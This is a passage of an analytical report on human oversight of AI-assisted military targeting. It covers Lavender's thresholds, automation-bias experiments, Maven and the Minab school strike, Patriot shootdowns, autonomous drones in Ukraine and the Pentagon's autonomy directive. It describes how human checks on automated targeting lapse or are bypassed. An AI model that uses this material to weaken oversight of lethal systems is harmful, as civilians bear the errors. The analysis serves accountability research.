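| 70 | 25,500 | 29,100 | 54,600 | 53% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 adds 12,260 people, of whom 7,760, or 63 percent, are not militants. Errors grow because there are 32 non-militants for every militant, so wrongly flagging even a tiny percentage of them adds many names. An officer who approves names at 80 and still assumes 90 percent accuracy is relying on a test of a different list. +972 does not report that anyone repeated the sample check after the threshold changed.

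The person who sets the threshold therefore has more influence over who dies than the officer who approves each name. If Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders chose which confidence level to accept, an inspector should look at that choice first. Senior commanders did not always make such choices. One source told +972 that he once added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen.

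### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, is the usual explanation when human approval becomes a formality. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

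In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser had been extensively tested, they followed the human slightly more often than the algorithm, but when testing was still going on, they preferred the algorithm.

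Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index, then estimated how often people at each level changed their answer on an algorithm's advice. The rate was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 percent among people with a modest background, and fell to 16 percent at the top. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course might make them rely on AI more than no course would. But the experimenters did not assign anyone a level of knowledge, so other differences between these people may explain the pattern.

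Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than chance.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. To isolate real mistakes, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the civilians in 9 percent. Since the advice was correct in roughly half of the rounds, the rate for rounds in which the algorithm was wrong is a better measure. Kahn and colleagues estimate this rate at 8.3 percent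 for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and concludes that people distrusted the algorithm more often than they trusted it too much. The 45 percent figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, which is close to the total of about 524 easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have played.

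Kahn and colleagues call their result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It is encouraging, but they can't show that West Point's training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52, although the difference in the main result remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The two surveys were also three years apart.

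The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing, which is how a well-trained user should behave. The Israeli officers had similarly been told that a check of several hundred cases found the system 90 percent accurate, which would lead a sensible officer to relax. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. B. described checks that lapsed as confidence grew, which fits that finding.

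A survey leaves out most of what makes approval difficult in combat. Nobody died if a participant chose wrongly, no superior demanded more targets, and the task took about a quarter of an hour instead of weeks of night shifts. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, but the officers using Lavender did not. In the easier rounds, participants could also check the advice against a guide, while an officer could not tell from a target's voice whether the target was a militant. The experiment also does not cover errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm.

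The advice in both experiments was also a bare label, "friendly" or "enemy". A language model can write a paragraph of reasons for its recommendation, and neither experiment tested whether officers would find a wrong but well-argued recommendation harder to reject.

Automation bias may be the wrong diagnosis for Lavender. The term describes a person who could check and doesn't bother. If an army instructs its staff to accept a list, they are following orders, which Kahn and colleagues class as a failure of the organisation rather than of the individual. Better training for the people who approve targets would do little in that case, because they already know they are not checking.

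### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

The main American decision-support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, named after Project Maven. It combines satellite images and other intelligence, uses computer vision to identify objects, and presents possible targets to commanders. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

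Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Maven has probably improved since then, and the figures don't cover its other jobs, such as combining databases and ranking targets. A language model, Anthropic's Claude, helped with those jobs in the Iran war.

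*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. In the first 24 hours of the war, which began on February 28, 2026, Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, according to Air Force Times. The newspaper also describes the software drafting a legal justification for each strike. An officer who receives a target and its legal justification from the same system has one less reason to stop and think.

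A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer for each decision because many teams work at once and staff prepare many targets long before a war. Twenty teams, for example, would have had almost half an hour for each target. The Pentagon has not published how long its officers spent on each target or how many of Maven's recommendations they rejected.

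### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the deaths at 182. Bloomberg News had asked Dario Amodei about this strike.

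Headlines about the strike on an Iranian school disagree on whether AI or humans were to blame. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, mentions only AI in its title, but its text lists overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the neighbouring naval complex of Iran's Revolutionary Guards would have been a "deliberate target", one that staff select in advance. It adds that the military currently uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

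The school building had once been part of the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target, according to Just Security, a legal and policy site. A preliminary military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that old intelligence had led to the error. Nothing public suggests that an image-recognition program mistook the school for a barracks, since people had applied the label and had not corrected it for about ten years.

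Bloomberg's investigation, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, found that Maven then used the outdated record and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. These people said some staff at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises the investigation, notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

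CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which staff ignored for "expediency". If that is right, staff overrode correct warnings from the software, which is the reverse of automation bias. Both accounts can be true, since staff in a hurry may accept the software's recommendations but dismiss warnings that would slow them down.

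No public account gives the name or rank of whoever approved the school as a target, or describes how long that person looked at it or what was on the screen. It is also unclear whether people working in Maven could see the warnings CNN's sources described, and whether the language model had any part in ranking this site. The most important unknown is whether staff without Maven would have caught the error, since they would have started from the same wrong label. With hours instead of minutes, somebody might have opened a recent photograph and seen the playground, but years of slower work had not corrected the label.

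The Pentagon could answer most of this. It began a commander-ordered fact-finding inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, led by a general from outside the responsible chain of command, as Lawfare explains. That gives the inquiry some independence, but it still reports to the organisation under investigation. The findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections. By October 23 the Pentagon had not published them or announced a date for doing so.

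### Whether software makes fewer mistakes

Defenders of these systems reply that people also make terrible mistakes without software. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after American forces misidentified them. Both strikes happened before language models had any part in ranking targets. B. made the argument from inside the Israeli army, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more "than a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

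Software could very likely have helped in Minab. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to check target lists against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd. A program can compare thousands of entries overnight without becoming less thorough. Central Command appears to agree, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported in September that the command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

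An army can use AI to check targets or to produce more of them. RUSI judges that the Israeli army in Gaza used it more for speed than for accuracy. A lower error rate can go together with more mistakes. If a staff selects 100 targets and gets 10 percent wrong, it makes 10 mistakes. If software helps the same staff select 1,000 targets and halves the error rate, the staff makes 50. A commander might still accept the extra mistakes if attacking the other 950 targets shortened the war, but would have to defend that as a decision about how many people to attack, not as an improvement in accuracy. For junior militants, there was no human error rate for Lavender to improve on, because the army had not tracked them before the war.

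Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that officials claimed targeting in the Iran campaign, including at Minab, was still better than it could have been without Maven. It gives no figures, and the Pentagon has published none that would let anyone test the claim.

To test human approval, the system would have to store the score for every recommendation, the threshold then in force, the sources and their dates, and any warnings, along with who dismissed them. It would also have to record what the reviewing officer opened, for how long, and what the officer decided. An ordinary audit log already contains most of this. In the Minab case, such a log would show whether anyone had looked at a photograph taken after 2016.

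Approval rates from these logs are hard to interpret without the list's error rate. If officers approve 99 percent of a list, the list may be accurate or the officers may not be reading it. But if a separate check shows that 100 of 1,000 entries are wrong, officers who rejected only 10 entries must have approved at least 90 wrong ones. An army can also test how many errors its officers catch by adding entries it knows to be false and removing them before anyone can act on them.

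Two groups of officers could work through the same old cases, one with the system and one without, to compare the software with unaided staff. An independent team could then establish what each site or person had really been. That last step is the hardest. Investigators can visit a school or look at photographs of it, but if a man was killed at home in Gaza because his phone had once belonged to somebody else, the only evidence may be in the attacking army's files.

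## Patriot missile batteries and jammed drones

The officers who approved Lavender's targets could have taken longer over each one, but the people supervising some other weapons do not have that option. The crew of a Patriot air-defence battery may have about a minute to decide whether to fire, and a pilot whose drone has lost its radio link cannot intervene.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. A typical battery has a radar, a control station, several launchers and support vehicles, according to *Patriot*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track", and software classifies the track, for example as a ballistic missile or as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The classification depends on how the object flies and whether it answers a coded radio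 query. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers automatically, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF).

Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator's confusion or delay has the same effect as approval. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of the two modes by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the automatic mode's rules came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is full of aircraft and mistakes are more likely.

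When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to direct each one. The Army was delighted with the results. Hawley says it then cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews, although he had warned about relying on automation in a 1992 paper.

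### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the air force's inquiry, which found a long chain of failures.

The chain of failures began with the Tornado's transponder. It passed a test before take-off, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The air force had procedures for aircraft without a working transponder, but the crew could follow them only if they knew about the fault.

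The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft on its way home. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though if the aircraft's transponder had lost all power, it presumably wouldn't have answered Mode 1 either.

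As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew's screen now showed a missile coming straight at them, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed, but a real missile could have killed them. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

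### The F/A-18

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the batteries could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On April 2 two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from Baghdad past Patriot batteries near Karbala. An early-warning aircraft had identified both as friendly, but Patriot listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks to that aircraft's, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the Navy. Patriot then reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it defended. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired within seconds and killed Lieutenant Nathan White,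 the pilot of one of the F/A-18s.

Commanders had meant the standby setting to give the decision to fire back to a person. But under that setting, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire, and the officer who gave the order to get ready either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

The accounts disagree about what the radar had detected. CNA writes that the system mistook the leading aircraft for a missile, while Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. The Patriot missile, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, then searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command said that two batteries had reported the same threat, which made the operators "increasingly confident", and that the command centre then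 ordered the launch of two missiles. This may be a different description of the order to make the launchers ready.

The disagreement matters because the two explanations require different remedies. A better transponder can save an aircraft that software has mistaken for a missile, but it can't correct a track that no aircraft produced. If interference caused both batteries' reports, their agreement wasn't evidence that either was correct.

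### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was assigned to defend, and probably stopped every one. But as with Lavender, almost everything the system examined was harmless. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. The two fatal mistakes amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but by Hawley's count they made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements.

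The board identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched only a few missiles into a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

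After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile can hit before permission is given. Fortunately, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

The Army also added oversight to its firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. The British Ministry of Defence reported work on an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. But Hawley found that the Army had not made training substantially longer, that it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed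 from the script. A general had asked the laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that any training can fully prepare people for such work.

Air defences still sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 for a combination of reasons, some of them systemic, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

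### How a drone finishes an attack alone

A Patriot crew has a screen and a minute to decide, but a drone pilot in Ukraine can lose both the video feed and control of the drone when a jammer overwhelms the radio link with noise. This tends to happen close to the target, because defenders put jammers near whatever they want to protect, and because trees and buildings block the signal as the drone comes down.

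Terminal guidance is onboard software that flies a drone over the last stretch to its target. In its simplest form, the pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the video. The drone's computer stores what the marked patch of the image looks like and searches for it in each new frame. If the truck drifts to the left of the picture, the autopilot turns left, repeating this correction many times a second until impact. The drone doesn't need a radio link after the pilot has marked the target and the computer has locked on. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away flies for another 18 seconds.

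Before the link fails, the pilot decides which object to attack, whether it is a lawful target and whether anyone nearby is in danger. After that, nobody can call off the attack or correct the software if it loses a target truck behind smoke and picks up a similar one.

Software can also recognise whole classes of object, so a drone can search for a truck without the operator having to mark a particular one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that can wait over an area before crashing into a target, may switch between attacks that a human has authorised and attacks that its AI carries out alone.

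In June 2026 pilots in Ukraine were still flying their drones by hand and leaving only the last stretch to neural networks, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026). In August, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, 2026) cited an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment who said Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can complete an attack after losing their communications link. By October jamming might already have been losing its effect, according to *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026).

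It is harder to judge how well such drones perform. A hit rate is weak evidence of control unless someone has checked what the drones hit, because destroying the wrong truck may still count as a hit. Performance in one place also may not carry over to another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that recognition software often gets worse quickly in conditions unlike its training data, and give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A defender can exploit the software's reliance on appearance by putting out dummy targets, a countermeasure that LB.ua also discusses.

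### The argument against a mandatory link

A law could require that a human be able to stop any weapon until the moment of impact. Armed forces object that this would make drones useless where they need them most. If a drone had to abort whenever it lost contact with its operator, an enemy who read the law would know that a jammer could protect a tank.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who calls direct human control over every aspect of an attack impractical. Deveraux adds that American policy already burdens units that have poor communications, because a weapon that cannot complete its mission within its limits must get new instructions, return to base or destroy itself.

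This argument is strong when the pilot has already marked the target. A mandatory link would help only if something changed in the last 18 seconds, and it would prevent most of the army's attacks in heavily jammed areas. Nobody can recall an artillery shell once it has been fired, either. The argument is much weaker for a drone that picks its own target, because jamming at the end of the flight doesn't explain why nobody chose the target beforehand.

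Both armies also fly drones linked to their operators by a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Radio jammers cannot affect this link, but the cable limits the drones' range and can snag.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Russia seems to have gone beyond terminal guidance with the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. In early July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported that Russian forces had begun using an autonomous version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). One that had hit a Ukrainian facility carried a camera and a computer but no antenna for an operator's commands (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*), so nobody could have called it off even without jamming.

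On July 6 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. These were the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from such a system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing The New York Times. Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials and experts said that the drone had chosen its target without a human operator and that its small Nvidia computer had been trained to recognise gas tanks and navigate by images of the terrain.

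This account comes from one side in the war, but the investigators had unusually good evidence. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that the recognition software in the wreckage was unencrypted and still readable. An enemy laboratory therefore provided something close to an independent check on a weapon whose owner would never have allowed one. Russia can prevent such checks in future by encrypting the software.

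### Limits set before launch

If nobody can intervene during an attack, people can only restrict the weapon beforehand. Deveraux suggests a checklist for mission planners that covers the flight path, the area where the weapon may attack, how long it may operate without human contact and which targets it may attack in each phase. The main limits prevent different mistakes, and each can fail.

| Limit | What it is meant to prevent | How it can fail |
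|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks outside a zone the commander has examined | Jamming can also block satellite navigation, so the drone may misjudge its position |
| Time | Attacks based on an outdated decision | People can enter the area before the time runs out |
| Target type | Attacks on anything outside the permitted class | The software may misclassify an object, or the class may include civilian objects |
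| Self-deactivation | A lost drone that goes on searching or lies armed on the ground | The mechanism may break, and the enemy may recover the drone |

The Zaporizhzhia attack shows the weakness of limiting targets by type. If the Ukrainian account is right, the software was looking for a particular class of object. But a class such as "gas tank" includes the tanks at a civilian filling station, and their appearance doesn't show who uses them.

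Time limits are the easiest to enforce, because no jammer can stop a clock inside the drone. A shorter limit also reduces how much a commander needs to know. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in 18 seconds, so if a drone is 18 seconds from a truck and the pilot sees an empty road for 250 metres around it, the pilot can be fairly sure that no car at that speed will get there first. In half an hour the same car covers 25 kilometres, so a commander who sends a drone to search for that long would have to predict the traffic across a whole district.

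Confining a weapon to a small area can make up for poor target recognition. Deveraux cites an American paper from 2018 that imagines a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. If the whole complex is a military objective, it matters less which part of it the software selects. Choosing a type of target that is simple to track can have a similar effect. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, searches for radar signals, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard it as predictable because its tracking is simple. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists Harpy-type weapons and Patriot among those that have long been able to attack without a human firing each shot.

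Deveraux considers allowing autonomous weapons to attack only distinctive military equipment, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles. This would rule out attacks on people and on trucks that look like civilian ones. He rejects the restriction as a general rule because it would make the weapons less useful, and would rather let commanders judge each mission.

### Whether limits set in advance amount to control

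A pilot who can turn a drone away controls it during the attack, while a planner who sets its area and timer controls it only beforehand and cannot respond to later events. Deveraux argues that humans always control autonomous weapons, because people design them, assign their missions and decide where and when to use them. He wants the Pentagon to define human involvement so broadly that no weapon could count as outside human control. But a definition that every weapon meets cannot help anyone tell safe weapons from dangerous ones.

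CNA has better evidence for control in advance. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan did some of its work earlier, for instance by studying normal civilian life in an area before an operation. It killed and injured fewer civilians, apparently without making its missions less effective. People making the final decision had often been wrong, and about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in the country resulted from misidentification. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew watched two vehicles, later three, for about three and a half hours and mistook the passengers for fighters. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties.

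CNA correctly concludes that a human at the trigger does not guarantee a good outcome, but the Uruzgan attack ended because the helicopter pilots noticed people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, and stopped firing. A weapon following limits set that morning would probably have continued. The improvements in Afghanistan also came from planning attacks better while keeping human control during them.

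Limits set in advance count as control if they are narrow enough for the commander to consider and approve everything the weapon might hit. A pilot who marks a truck 18 seconds before impact usually meets this test, and so does a commander who confines a weapon to an enemy headquarters. Someone who sends a drone into a city to look for gas tanks does not, unless they are willing to hit any filling station, in which case the weapon is under control but the attack is probably a war crime.

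Patriot's classification criteria were also limits set in advance, and they failed the same test. They covered a British aircraft approaching its base normally, a target no coalition commander would have approved. The crew had a minute to decide whether to fire, which was supposed to compensate for the broad criteria, but they lacked both the information and the training to use it.

An inspector applying the test needs to know what the limits were. Deveraux proposes mandatory investigations of unintended attacks and a shared database of them, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation accidents. For drones, each entry would need to include the permitted area and targets, the time limit and the software version. The operator's equipment can store these settings at launch, so they are available even if the drone is destroyed.

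## The American directive on autonomous weapons and the talks at the United Nations

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs American commanders' use of weapons sent out with limits fixed beforehand. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the latest publicly known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 version neither prohibited autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version does neither, though people sometimes take the directive for a ban. It sorts weapons by who selects the target, requires tests of all of them, and sends some to three senior officials for approval.

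The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and no updated version is publicly known.

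The president's memorandum requires the update to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI faster. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor their operation and results and take corrective action. The definition does not cover how much time that person has to act or whether anyone outside checks. In a letter to Hegseth that June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment (Gallego, 2026). He had some reason to ask, because Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" implied, according to the Arms Control Association, that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

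### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator can override, such as Patriot in automatic mode, also count as autonomous, and the directive calls them "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

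A drone that flies the last 500 metres to a truck its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous, since a person chose the truck. A drone that looks for gas tanks is autonomous, because a person chose only the class of object and the drone selects the particular tank.

These definitions are weak because they rely on the word "intended". Some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but the armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", as Just Security points out. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon in its autonomous mode without the required approval, but the hardware may not prevent it. An inspector would need a log of each attack to tell which mode a unit used.

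The directive also leaves out whole categories, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon system.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Leaving the term open can be justified, because a crew facing twenty incoming missiles cannot consider each one, while a unit hunting a single vehicle in a town has time to look. But an inspector would find it hard to show that anyone broke such an open standard. A commander could honestly believe that drawing a search area in the morning was enough judgment for an attack that afternoon. The campaign group Article 36, by contrast, wants a person to start each attack.

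The requirements that accompany the phrase are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for input. Its controls must show its status, provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. The last requirement is relevant to the case of the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to get ready and did not realise, or forgot, that the system would then fire.

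The directive also allows for some mistakes. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and the directive gives no figure for those levels.

### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval from three officials before formal development, which usually starts once there is a preliminary design. It needs approval again before fielding, which means making it available for operational use.

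| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and procedures allow for it |
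| Failures | The design minimises them and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

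These officials outrank the unit that will use the weapon, but they all work for the secretary who wants it in service. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, holds the research and engineering post.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons. The second and third are operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment, either to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks or to protect uncrewed vehicles. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does. The Patriot missile system appears to qualify for exemption as a defensive system, although it killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

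The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", if one of the reviewing officials asks. The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality. But the directive doesn't say what counts as urgent or when a waiver expires, and it doesn't require anyone to tell Congress. (The defence act for fiscal year 2025 separately requires annual reports to Congress on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons.)

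Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or every one that did had received a waiver. When Human Rights Watch (2023) and other groups attended a briefing on the new version of the directive, an official would not comment on individual systems. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

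### One munition through the process

A hypothetical loitering munition circles for up to 40 minutes over a 10-by-10-kilometre square and attacks any air-defence radar truck it recognises. An operator sets the area and the time limit but does not choose the truck. The weapon would need both reviews because it isn't defensive and "radar truck" is a class of target.

At the first review, the army that wants the munition must explain how its commanders will exercise judgment. It can cite the square, the time limit and the list of permitted targets. It must also show what the munition will do if its satellite navigation fails, and how the design accounts for trucks that merely look like radar trucks. The three officials then check the test plans and the preliminary legal opinion.

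The tests are harder. Suppose the square contains five radar trucks and 2,000 other trucks. If the software inspects every truck and mistakes one in a thousand ordinary trucks for a radar truck, it will find two false targets on average. To be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is no worse than one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent looks at ordinary trucks without a mistake, because software with that error rate would have about a 5 percent chance of getting them all right. Those trucks also have to resemble the ones in the country where the army will fight. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and leaves officials to set the number.

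At the second review, the officials judge results rather than plans. They must confirm that trained soldiers can understand the munition's controls, that the tests included an enemy trying to fool it, and that somebody will keep watching for changes that could cause failures.

The army could avoid both reviews by buying the same munition and requiring operators to mark every truck themselves. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the army intends no autonomous use, even with the same recognition software on board.

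### When an update changes the weapon

If the manufacturer sends new software six months later, the directive requires tests to confirm that the update has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval.

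An update that adds fuel trucks to the target list should go back to the senior officials, but one that trains the software on pictures of snow probably shouldn't if they had already approved winter use. An update could also keep radar trucks as the only listed target but lower the score at which the munition attacks. The munition might then hit many more vehicles that aren't radar trucks, as the example of Lavender's threshold showed.

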